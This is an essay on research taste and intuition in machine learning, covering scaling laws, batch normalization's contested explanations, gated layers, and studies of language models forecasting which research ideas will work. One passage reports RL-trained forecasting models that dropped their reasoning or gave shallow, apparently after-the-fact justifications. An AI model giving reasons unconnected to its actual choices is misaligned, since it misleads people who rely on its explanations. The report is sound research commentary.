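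One of these checks is the loss before any training. A network that sorts images into ten classes and has learned nothing should give each class a probability of about 1/10, so its loss should be −ln(1/10) ≈ 2.30. A very different number points to a mistake in the set-up. Another check is to train on a handful of examples until the network has memorised them, because a network that cannot do this is broken. Karpathy also gives default choices, such as copying the architecture of the most closely related paper and starting with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.0003. A beginner can follow these written instructions to do what an experienced researcher may do without thinking.

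Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023), by Varun Godbole, George Dahl and three colleagues, explains how to design a fair comparison. Suppose a team wants to know whether more layers help. The best learning rate may depend on the number of layers, so the team should tune it separately for each depth. Otherwise the deeper network might perform worse only because its learning rate suited the shallower one. In this comparison, the playbook calls the number of layers a scientific hyperparameter and the learning rate a nuisance hyperparameter. Tuning every nuisance hyperparameter takes too much compute, so the team has to hold some constant, and deciding which ones are safe to hold constant still takes judgment.

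In a few cases researchers have replaced the feel with a formula. How large to make a language model on a given compute budget was once largely a matter of judgment. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained over 400 models and fitted the results with a scaling law:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In the formula, its limited size adds 0.05 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.25, so it was far too large for its data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly the same compute, but the two terms become 0.08 and 0.16, which lowers the predicted loss from 1.99 to 1.94. DeepMind trained this model, called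 Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Experience alone had not led the field to this answer. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) had used an earlier scaling law to recommend much larger models trained on relatively little data. Porian and colleagues (2024) traced the disagreement to how the OpenAI team had counted the compute used by the last layer, how slowly it had raised the learning rate at the start of training, and how it had tuned the optimizer at different sizes. The OpenAI team was very experienced, and experienced researchers are supposed to have a feel for such details.

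### Yolo runs

Researchers sometimes change many things at once on instinct, which they call a yolo run, from "you only live once". The usual advice is to change one thing at a time, which shows what each change does but is slow. Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that he followed this advice himself, but had several times seen someone set up an ambitious new model mainly by intuition and get a leading result on the first or second try. He did not know how they did it. Yi Tay, a co-founder of the start-up Reka, said that year that his team lacked the resources for the systematic tests he knew from Google, so it relied on instinct and a few short trial runs.

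Suppose such a run has 20 settings that all have to be acceptable. To have an even chance of succeeding at least once in two independent tries, a researcher must get each setting right about 94% of the time. That is easier than it would be if every setting were a guess, because researchers take many settings from earlier runs, and some settings work over a wide range of values. Wei also didn't say how many yolo runs failed, and people are less likely to talk about failures.

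If the skill is real, one reason a manual would not capture it is that the right value of one setting depends on the others. Twenty settings form 190 pairs, so a manual with a rule for every pair would be too long to use, and a short one would miss most of the interactions. Polanyi would say that the researcher sees the recipe as a whole, the way people see a face.

Some evidence suggests that written criteria miss part of what researchers value. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that predict people's choices in fields from jokes to mathematics. One was trained on the texts themselves, the other only on each text's scores on written criteria and programmed checks. For academic papers, the criteria and checks captured 64% of what the text-trained model could predict about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58%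 for citations. When the two models disagreed about which paper in a group was the most cited, the text-trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the other.

Two annotators then looked at texts that the criteria had underrated, drawn from several fields. They often noticed novelty, clear writing or a surprising turn, which they could name but found hard to describe further. Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap but do not claim that it consists of tacit knowledge. The study also concerns finished papers, and judging those differs from judging an experiment that nobody has run.

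### How researchers acquire taste

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of neural networks, treats intuition as only one part of research taste. He also includes a conceptual framework, meaning explicit knowledge of a field's principles, results and methods, which lets researchers explain a gut feeling or overrule it. They also need a strategic picture of which problems matter, and enough conviction to continue after setbacks. He is wary of conviction because people usually become confident long before their intuitions become correct.

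Nanda compares learning taste to training a network, which starts out bad and improves with examples. But researchers get few examples. They may learn within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months to find out whether a project was worth starting. So he advises them to learn more from each example by predicting the result beforehand and working out afterwards whether luck, execution or judgment explains it.

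A mentor is the quickest source of more examples. Before asking which of two experiments to run, a student can predict the mentor's answer and reasons, then look closely at any differences. This teaches the student to agree with the mentor, which helps only as far as the mentor is right, and experienced researchers often disagree. Students can also practise on papers by guessing the results before reading them, though published papers report too few failures.

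Oliver Sourbut, who writes about the automation of AI research, describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information, meaning how much an experiment would teach, rather than a feel for what will work. Suppose a lab has a method that raises a score by 1 point, and a new method that is equally likely to raise it by 4 or lower it by 4. The new method gains nothing on average, so without a test the lab should keep the old one. With a test, the lab can adopt the new method if it works and otherwise keep the old one, for an average gain of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 points. The test therefore adds 1.5 points on average, but someone who ranked ideas only by their average gain would skip it.

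According to Sourbut, researchers build up taste by observing experiments, their own or other people's, and it applies mainly to the domain they observed. General habits such as careful planning carry over to a new field, but researchers have to relearn a feel for which experiments are informative. Bergstra and Bengio found that the important hyperparameters changed from one data set to the next, which suggests that a domain can be quite narrow.

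Sourbut also compares taste to capital that loses value as the field moves on. If a researcher gains one unit of taste per year and loses 20% of the total each year, the total levels off at five units. If the yearly loss is 50%, it levels off at two, and a veteran of twenty years would have hardly more useful taste than someone with five years' experience. The comparison probably exaggerates how quickly taste loses value, since some knowledge lasts, such as Karpathy's check of the initial loss, which works as well today as it did in 2019.

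### When to trust an intuition

Psychologists have studied when to trust the intuition of experts in other professions. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree, but reached a shared view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They describe intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds the expert of something they learned before. Intuition is trustworthy if the environment is regular enough for such cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted.

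One of their examples concerns nurses who could tell that a premature baby had an infection before the blood test showed it. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. Researchers then asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they had used, some of which were missing from the medical literature. Machine learning researchers might also reveal more if asked about particular cases than if asked for general advice.

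Small experiments meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well. Someone who runs ten short experiments per working day sees more than 2,000 results a year, most of them within hours. A small difference between results may come from the random start, but repeating the runs can settle that. Very large training runs are much worse for building intuition. A team whose runs take three months each sees four results a year, and if it changes many things at once, nobody can be sure which change caused the result.

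Researchers also see the results of too few large runs to tell whether their judgment about them is any good. Someone who predicts by tossing a coin has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five large runs right, but only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting at least 70 out of 100 small experiments right. Few researchers record their predictions, so direct measurements of their accuracy are rare. Because large runs are so few, intuition about them must come mostly from small ones, and it is reliable only to the extent that the two behave alike. Scaling laws help predict a large model's loss from small runs, but a change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one.

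Prompt feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. Something similar can happen in machine learning when researchers spend more time tuning the ideas they believe in. Those ideas then tend to perform better, and the researchers become more confident in their intuition. Tuning every idea equally would prevent this, but it would also use compute on ideas the researchers expect to fail.

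## Whether intuition that works counts as understanding

The physician who spread typhoid correctly predicted which patients would fall ill, but he did not understand why. A machine learning researcher whose hunches usually work could be in a similar position. The reply from intuition denies this, and its argument has four steps:

1. The space of possible experiments is vast, and few of them improve anything.
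2. Researchers find improvements far more often than they would by choosing blindly.
3. Researchers therefore have information about what works.
4. Having such information is a form of understanding.

### From success to information

The space is certainly vast, but step 1 also depends on good experiments being rare, and in a well-designed search space they may be common. They do seem to be rare among changes to an already good model. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of variants of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in a single codebase with fixed hyperparameters. Of the 51 variants in their main comparison, 15 ended pre-training with a lower loss than the standard model, and several of those were slower or had many more parameters. Some of the other 36 were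 meant to save memory rather than lower the loss, but many came from papers that had reported better results.

Whether step 2 holds depends on what "blindly" means. If it means changing random characters in a training program, step 2 is almost certainly true, because such changes nearly always break the program and any programmer can do better. A random choice among the changes that a competent beginner would suggest is harder to beat, and there is little direct evidence for step 2 in that sense. The 15 successes out of 51 don't settle this, because most of the 51 ideas had already worked for somebody, and nobody knows how many others their inventors had dropped.

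If researchers do beat the harder standard, and not by luck, step 3 follows. The judge from the earlier example, whose approval multiplied the odds of success by 4, provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of evidence for each idea that passes. But the information need not be in the researcher's head, since much of it is in default settings, software libraries and published architectures, which a beginner can copy. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that no one individual holds scientific understanding, so perhaps the field understands deep learning better than any of its members. That would not support the claim about experienced researchers.

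Step 4 is the most doubtful. A table of the best learning rates for a hundred networks contains information about what works. Someone can use it to choose a good learning rate without understanding anything, so understanding must require more than information.

### Four marks of understanding

Many philosophers of science distinguish understanding from merely having information by what a person can do with the information. Henk de Regt (2015) identifies understanding with the skill of using a theory to predict how a system will behave. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Barman, Caron, de Regt and colleagues propose to measure this skill with questions about facts, about why something happens, and about what would happen if circumstances were different. They treat understanding as a matter of degree and give no weight to the feeling of understanding.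 This is reasonable, because people often feel sure that they know how a helicopter stays in the air and then explain it wrongly.

This work suggests four marks of understanding:

- **Predicting results.** Scientists who understand a theory can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. A researcher might foresee that a change will make training unstable.
- **Knowing what to change.** When a run fails, the researcher can say which change would fix it and which would make no difference.
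- **Carrying knowledge to new cases.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of an engine they have never seen before.
- **Giving a correct explanation.** De Regt's formal criterion for understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation that fits the evidence, does not contradict itself and draws on a theory that scientists can work with.

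Intuition could have the first three marks of understanding without the fourth, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to give reasons. She holds that a chicken-sexer, who sorts chicks by sex without being able to say how, may well know the answer, but that it is much less plausible that someone understands the American Civil War and cannot explain any of it. Stephen Grimm thinks that people can also understand something without being able to explain it. A researcher with good intuition is more like a mechanic than a chicken-sexer, because a chicken-sexer has nothing to repair.

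De Regt does not require a theory to be true for it to provide understanding, because scientists often understand things using idealised or false theories. For example, Newton's theory of gravity is strictly false, but engineers who use it still understand orbits. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, hold that the deepest understanding requires sufficient truth but not novel predictions. A researcher who predicts well but explains badly would therefore do better by de Regt's standard than by theirs.

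### Batch normalization and its explanations

Batch normalization, which Rahimi and Recht had named as a technique that works for unknown reasons, is a well-documented case of a good method with a doubtful explanation. For each signal inside the network, the program collects the values that the signal takes across the current batch of examples. It subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales the result:

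$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

Here σ² is the variance of the values, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network learns γ and β along with its other parameters, so it can undo the normalization if that lowers the loss.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) arrived at batch normalization by analogy. Researchers had long known that a network learns faster when its inputs have a mean of zero and equal variances. Each layer inside a network also has inputs, which are the outputs of the layers below. Every training step changes those lower layers, so each layer has to keep adapting to shifting inputs. Ioffe and Szegedy called this "internal covariate shift" and designed batch normalization to reduce it. With batch normalization and other changes it made possible,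 such as a higher learning rate, a leading image classifier reached its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps.

They also diagnosed a failure along the way. In early experiments they had computed the normalization outside gradient descent, and the model blew up. To see why, suppose that a layer adds a learned constant b to its input u, and that a training step raises b by Δb. Normalization subtracts the mean, which has also risen by Δb:

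$$(u + b + \Delta b) - \text{mean}(u + b + \Delta b) = (u + b) - \text{mean}(u + b)$$

The output and the loss stay the same, so the next step raises b again, and b grows without limit. Ioffe and Szegedy solved the problem by making the normalization part of the network, so that the gradient calculation includes it. In this case they knew what to change and could correctly explain why.

Their explanation, that batch normalization works by making each layer's inputs more stable, did less well. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested it on an image classifier by adding random noise to the signals just after each batch normalization layer and changing the noise's distribution at every training step. This made each layer's inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalization, which should have cancelled the benefit if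 the explanation were right. But the noisy network trained almost as fast as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without. The same amount of noise stopped a network without batch normalization from training at all.

They then tried a broader definition of the shift. For each layer, they compared the gradient before and after updating the layers below it. A large difference means that the direction of the layer's planned update no longer fits. Networks with batch normalization often showed more of this shift than networks without it. In a 25-layer linear network, there was almost no shift without batch normalization. With it, the two gradients were nearly uncorrelated, yet the network reached a much lower loss.

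Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. A gradient gives the best direction only at the current point, but on a smooth surface it remains a good guide for some distance, so training can take larger steps. They found that gradients changed far less along a step when the network used batch normalization, and proved that batch normalization makes the surface smoother under certain conditions. Other ways of normalizing the signals worked about as well, even though they made the inputs shift more than they do without normalization. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that batch normalization's benefit "might be somewhat serendipitous".

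Later work has also cast doubt on part of the new explanation. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that during training the curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there, with or without batch normalization. Santurkar and colleagues had used a learning rate of 0.1 in one experiment, and their measure of smoothness hovered around 20 for both networks. In another experiment, they had measured smoothness over a distance 30 times as long as the actual training step, and the difference between the networks disappeared when smoothness was measured over the actual step.

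The 2021 paper therefore finds no evidence that batch normalization smooths the surface along the training path, though it confirms that the method speeds up training. It adds that the measurements over longer distances may explain why networks with batch normalization tolerate larger steps. Some form of the smoothing explanation may still be correct, because most of the paper's experiments computed each step from the whole data set, which is not how people usually train networks.

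*Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (Dannemann and Junike, 2025) makes a smaller correction. Santurkar and colleagues had also claimed to prove that batch normalization gives training a better starting point. Dannemann and Junike refuted the proof with a network of one neuron and three data points. The title overstates their result, since one counterexample shows only that the benefit is not guaranteed, but they are right that researchers do not yet fully understand how batch normalization works.

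There are other explanations for why batch normalization works. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that it helps by separating the length of a layer's weights from their direction. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a theory in which it favours short paths through the network early in training. Teaching texts also differ. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents batch normalization as a remedy for internal covariate shift, while *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) leans towards the smoothing explanation.

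Ioffe and Szegedy did well on three of the four marks. They correctly expected faster training and higher learning rates, knew how to repair a failed version, and had a method that worked in many networks they had never tried. They miss the fourth even on De Regt's account, which tolerates false theories but still requires the explanation to fit the evidence. The wrong explanation also limited what they could predict. Anyone who relied on it would have expected the added noise to ruin training, and would have rejected the alternative normalizations that shifted the inputs more. Intuition without a correct explanation can be good at broad questions, such as whether to normalize, but unreliable on finer ones.

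### Speculation and "divine benevolence"

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, use batch normalization as their main example of researchers presenting speculation as explanation. They point out that Ioffe and Szegedy wrote about internal covariate shift, the change in a layer's inputs, as though stating technical facts, but never specified how to measure it. Without a measure, nobody could check whether batch normalization reduced the shift. Later authors repeated the idea as established, in one case calling it "well-known" that this shift makes deep networks hard to optimize.

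Lipton and Steinhardt want researchers to share their intuitions but label them as such. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, because it confines its comparison between dropout and sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation". They also admit that they have presented speculation as explanation in their own papers.

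In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) avoided the problem by offering no explanation. A standard Transformer contains layers that multiply their input by a matrix, set negative values to zero and multiply by a second matrix. Shazeer replaced the first two steps with a gated unit, which multiplies the input by two different matrices, in most versions passes one of the results through a simple nonlinear function, and then multiplies the two results together, number by number. The extra matrix would have made the model larger, so he cut the width of these layers from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters the same (3 × 2,048 = 2 × 3,072).

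Shazeer tested five gated and three ungated versions of a Transformer layer. The best gated version reached a loss of 1.633, compared with 1.677 for the standard layer, and all five gated versions beat all three ungated ones. If gating made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in 56. Shazeer wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". He had reason to think gating might work, because other researchers had already used it in a different kind of language model, but he could not say why it did.

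An explanation came six years later, when gated layers were already common in open language models. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, studied two-layer networks in a simplified setting where the speed of training depends on a condition number κ. It compares how fast the network learns the easiest and the hardest patterns in its data. After t steps, the loss is at most

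$$L_t \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t L_0$$

With κ = 1,000, this bound takes about 6,900 steps to fall by a factor of 1,000, while with κ = 100 it takes about 690. Lyu and colleagues show that gating lowers κ by a factor that grows with the number of input dimensions. In experiments with larger models, they found that gating mainly speeds up training and does little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and new data. Two-layer networks are much simpler than language models, so this explanation too could need revision. But Shazeer made a good choice in 2020 without this explanation, so any understanding behind that choice must have consisted of something else.

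### Selection without insight

According to a rival account, the field's success required very little individual insight. Thousands of people try things, publish what works and forget what doesn't. Others copy the successes, and after a few years the surviving methods look as if they came from people with unusual insight.

Suppose that 10,000 researchers test ten ideas each, and that every idea has a 2% chance of working, whoever proposes it. About 2,000 of the ideas work. Most researchers have no successes, but about nine have three or more, purely by luck. Those nine will probably win prizes, advise students and give talks about their intuition, and they may sincerely believe in it.

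Selection also explains why a doubtful explanation can last. Everyone who trains a network with batch normalization finds out whether it works, but ordinary training runs do not test whether it works by reducing internal covariate shift. Researchers can also credit a success to the wrong cause. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of published gains attributed to new architectures had come from better hyperparameter tuning. The LSTM, an older type of network that had hardly changed since 1997, beat the newer designs when Melis and colleagues tuned it equally well.

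But selection can only pick from what people try. In the earlier example with almost ten million recipes, 100,000 blind tests would cover about 1% of them. If people still find good methods, the ideas they try must already be much better than random. Selection also does not explain how Ioffe and Szegedy worked out why their first version blew up. And there are few of the largest training runs to select from, since only a few companies can afford them, although those companies can select among small experiments first.

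A defender of the selection account can accept all this and reply that the judgment involved is ordinary, because any competent programmer avoids absurd experiments and everyone in the field has read the same papers. The remaining dispute is whether experienced researchers choose better than the average person who tries things. Both accounts could be partly true, since an individual may learn as the field does, by trying many things and remembering what worked. They would still differ on whether those memories help with experiments unlike any the researcher has seen.

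### Evidence that would tell the accounts apart

Forecasts that researchers record before an experiment would be the most direct evidence, as long as they include ideas the researchers expect to fail and someone tests those too. Having beginners forecast the same experiments would show how much long experience adds to common knowledge.

Repeated success by the same researchers is also evidence, but only if it comes from ideas they test after being singled out for their earlier successes. Counting the earlier successes again would make luck look like skill. In the example, the nine lucky researchers go on to test 90 more ideas. Luck alone would give them about 2 more successes, while a true hit rate of 20% would give them 18.

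Shazeer's record shows how hard this is to do with real careers. Of the 15 variants that beat the standard Transformer in the comparison by Fedus and colleagues, 7 were ideas he had proposed or helped develop for that architecture: the five gated layers and two designs that send each word to a different part of the network. He also co-invented the Transformer. Luck seems unlikely to explain all of this success. But he stands out because he succeeded. He also co-authored the comparison and helped write the software it used. Well-known researchers at large companies also get more compute and stronger collaborators, which would raise their success rate even if their judgment were average.

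The third kind of evidence is whether improvements transfer to new settings, and the results are discouraging. Fedus and colleagues found that the Transformer variants that helped were mostly small changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or ideas that had originated in the codebase they used. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. For one variant, the Universal Transformer, they also tried 25 other configurations, and none matched the standard model. They suspect that many improvements depend on details of the software in which their inventors first tested them. If so, some of what researchers have learned about architectures may apply only to their own code.

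Gated layers did carry over to the other tasks in that comparison and to models that other companies built. But this doesn't show that researchers' judgment carries over, because if enough labs try enough methods, some will work everywhere, even if nobody could have predicted which ones. A better test would give researchers a list of new methods, each proven in only one codebase, and ask which will still help in another. Nobody would yet have filtered the methods by their results in the second codebase, so a researcher who answered well would have to know something about why the methods work, whether or not they could put it into words.

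## Learning from past results which ideas will work

Hiding the result of a published experiment turns the experiment into a forecasting test. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, did this with thousands of experiments and tested both language models and human experts. They showed each forecaster two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which had scored better. This is a form of outcome prediction, which means forecasting a result before running anything. TasteVal also tests outcome prediction.

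The team built the test by using a language model to extract the goal, the competing methods and the results from conference papers. The model then summarised each method without its results. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and perhaps unfairly, so the model summarised each rival from its own paper. The team paired only methods that the same paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on more of them. The 6,000 training pairs date from before June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published later, so the answer could not have been in that data.

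The system combines a retrieval program with a fine-tuned language model. The program finds older papers on related ideas and summarises them for the model. On 600 test pairs, this raised the score of GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning from 42% to 53% when the program read whole papers, but lowered it to 39% when it read only abstracts. Fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on examples of one task, produced the larger gain. Each example was a pair of ideas labelled with the winner. On the full test set, fine-tuning raised the score of GPT-4.1 with retrieval from just over 51% to 77%. Similar training raised the score of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45% to 54%.

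The scoring rule makes these numbers hard to compare with a coin toss. Language models often favour whichever option they read first, so Wen and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model chose the better idea both times. Suppose a model picks the same idea in both orders for a share c of the pairs, and is right on a share a of those. Then

$$\text{score} = c \times a$$

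A model that guesses separately each time has c = a = 1/2 and scores 25%, while a model that guesses once and sticks to its guess scores 50%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same rule and treats 25% as chance. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random. But if GPT-4.1 was consistent on 80% of the pairs, its 51% score means that it was right on 64% of those. Some of the jump to 77% may therefore come from learning to give the same answer twice.

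### Experts who did no better than a coin

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and assigned a panel of five to each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their topic. The panels judged 45 pairs in total, and each expert spent about nine minutes per pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%).

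Guessing by coin toss would give 22 or 23 correct answers out of 45 on average. Taking only the best expert on each topic gives 27 correct answers (60%), but this overstates the experts' skill because the team picked them by their scores on these same pairs. If five people guessed nine pairs by tossing coins, the best scorer would average 69%. The experts also agreed with their own panel's majority only 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected from five people tossing coins.

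This result is direct evidence against the claim that experienced researchers can tell which ideas will work. If they could, they would be expected to do better than chance on ideas from their own field. But with only 45 pairs, panels whose true accuracy was 60% would score 22 or lower about one time in twelve. The system's lead over the experts could also be due to chance, since two equally good forecasters with unrelated mistakes would end up at least seven pairs apart about one time in six.

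The pairs are also a filtered sample. Every idea was good enough to appear in a conference paper, at least as a baseline, so the experts had few bad ideas to reject. Suppose a judge's predictions correlate with true gains at 0.7 across all ideas, and both are normally distributed. If only the best tenth of ideas are published, the correlation among those is about 0.37. A judge who is very good at deciding which ideas to test could therefore look mediocre on published pairs. This doesn't explain why the system did better than the experts, because its pairs were filtered in the same way.

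The experts also lacked things they would normally have, such as the code and the results of their own earlier runs. No beginners took the test, so it cannot show how much experience helps.

The published winner may also not be the better idea. It is often the method the paper proposes, and its inventors may have tuned it more than its rivals. Many published gains disappeared when Narang, Fedus and colleagues rebuilt Transformer variants in a single codebase. A system trained on published results therefore learns to predict which idea a paper will report as better, which only partly matches which idea works better.

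Wen and colleagues also tested for cruder shortcuts. The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, and adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas did not make it favour them. It slightly favoured longer descriptions. A language model then suggested hundreds of other features that the system might rely on, such as mathematical complexity, and the team tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right on 81% of pairs when a feature pointed to the winner and on 69% when it pointed to the loser. The system seems to use such features without depending on them entirely. Some may be legitimate clues, since a method designed for a task could easily do better on it.

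A small test on unpublished work avoids publication bias. It used 33 pairs, each with a new idea and the baseline it was supposed to beat, and the system picked the better one in 21 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve. Always picking the baseline could also score above 50% if most of the new ideas failed.

### Ratings before and after the work

The new ideas in that test came from an experiment in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). Each of 43 researchers carried out one idea, assigned at random from the topics they had chosen. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as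 the data sets, but not the method. Reviewers who did not know where an idea came from then scored the finished work. In an earlier study, other experts had rated the same ideas before anyone had tried them.

| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
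| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the projects began, experts expected the AI ideas to be clearly more effective than the human ones. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored lower on every measure, although with 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on all four measures, by a statistically significant amount each time.

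The ratings also barely predicted which ideas within each group would work better. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ideas. With about 20 ideas per group and the usual noise in reviews, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4, but even that would make the ratings a weak guide to which ideas to run.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the ideas were carried out, many reviewers assumed that the method would be effective and judged how interesting it would be in that case. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once they had results, reviewers noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and how much computing the methods needed. Some AI ideas had also included evaluations that were impractical to run. The first reviewers were excited by a plan to have native speakers of several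 languages rate the output, but the researcher who carried it out had to use a language model as the judge instead. Planned human evaluations were replaced in this way for six AI ideas. Excluding those six from the analysis did not change the main results.

The experts in this study rated ideas on a ten-point scale, and those in the study by Wen and colleagues chose between two ideas. Neither group predicted results well from descriptions. A model trained to copy such ratings would mostly learn which ideas sound promising, which is a good reason to train on outcomes instead.

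### Bare outcomes and written reasons

The training data for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 named the winner of each pair but gave no reason. Wen and colleagues also tried to teach the model to reason in writing before it answered. They had GPT-4.1 write several chains of reasoning for each training pair, kept those that ended in the right answer and trained the model on them. The model trained this way scored 48%, compared with 77% for the one trained on outcomes alone and 51% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning.

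Mule and colleagues found a similar contrast in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, using pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. Training it on 10,619 outcomes without explanations raised its score from between 20% and 25% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. Training Qwen3-8B instead on explanations taken from the papers raised its score to only 37.5%.

These trained models resemble Polanyi's cyclist in that their knowledge shows in what they do, came from cases rather than rules, and has not been written down. The resemblance does not prove that knowledge about which ideas work cannot be put into words, or that forcing a model to use words destroys it.

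The experiments do not support such a strong conclusion, because the written reasons were poor training material. Suppose a model knows the answer to 10 pairs in 100 and guesses the rest. It gets 55 right, 45 of them by luck. If we keep only the reasoning that led to right answers, 82% of it comes from lucky guesses. The explanations that Mule and colleagues took from papers were probably better, but they covered only 170 pairs. The team also tried 1,369 pairs with reasoning written by GPT-5, again keeping only correct answers, and the score was only 25.5%. So a shortage of examples was not the only problem.

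They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasoning and receives a reward when its answer is right. This brought the score back to between 69% and 73%. The version with the highest score had stopped giving reasons partway through training, and when the team penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before answering. Another version gave shallow reasons, for example that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. A version that had first trained on explanations from papers wrote coherent reasons and scored 71.35%. But since the version that had stopped giving reasons scored slightly higher, the coherent reasons probably contributed little to the answers. They may have been justifications for choices made on other grounds.

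Written reasoning does help in other studies. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model choosing between two machine learning programs was right 61.3% of the time when it reasoned first and 55.9% when it answered directly. Bansal and colleagues found that, on their tasks, more reasoning improved the forecasts of the three strongest models but made little difference to the two weakest. Reasoning seems to help a capable model apply what it already knows. What a model learns from thousands of outcomes may be different, since so far models have been able to learn it only from outcomes.

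In Collins's terms, the evidence fits relational knowledge, which is tacit only because nobody has written it down. Researchers could claim a deeper kind of tacit knowledge only after looking for the rules behind a trained model's choices and failing to find them. Wen and colleagues started that search by testing 289 features, a few of which describe real tendencies in the system's choices.

It is also uncertain how well the learned knowledge generalizes. Mule and colleagues drew their training and test ideas from the same leaderboards and years, so their 77.1% does not show that the model can predict later research. Their best version scored 67.5% on the test pairs of Wen and colleagues, which is good for a small model with no access to other papers and suggests that some of the knowledge carries over. On recent leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the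 best version scored only 49.1%. Guessing would have scored 42.5% if the model was consistent on 85% of those pairs, roughly the level the trained models reached on language tasks.

### How much a real run reveals

No forecaster can be right every time, because the result of an experiment is partly luck. Zheng and colleagues collected 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 machine learning tasks and formed 18,438 pairs from them. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, picked the program with the higher test score in 61.5% of pairs without running either one. A rule that always chose the more complex program was right in 50.8%. Even running both programs and choosing the one with the higher validation score would have been right in only 72.2%. The model's improvement over a coin toss was therefore about half that of running both programs, which can take hours.

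The model also seemed to use facts about the data. On a smaller set of pairs, it was right 56.7% of the time when it saw only the task and the code, and 61.3% when it also read a description of the data (for instance, that one class was rare). A description of the wrong data set gave almost no benefit (56.8%). Choosing among more programs was harder. With five, the model picked the best one 31% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice.

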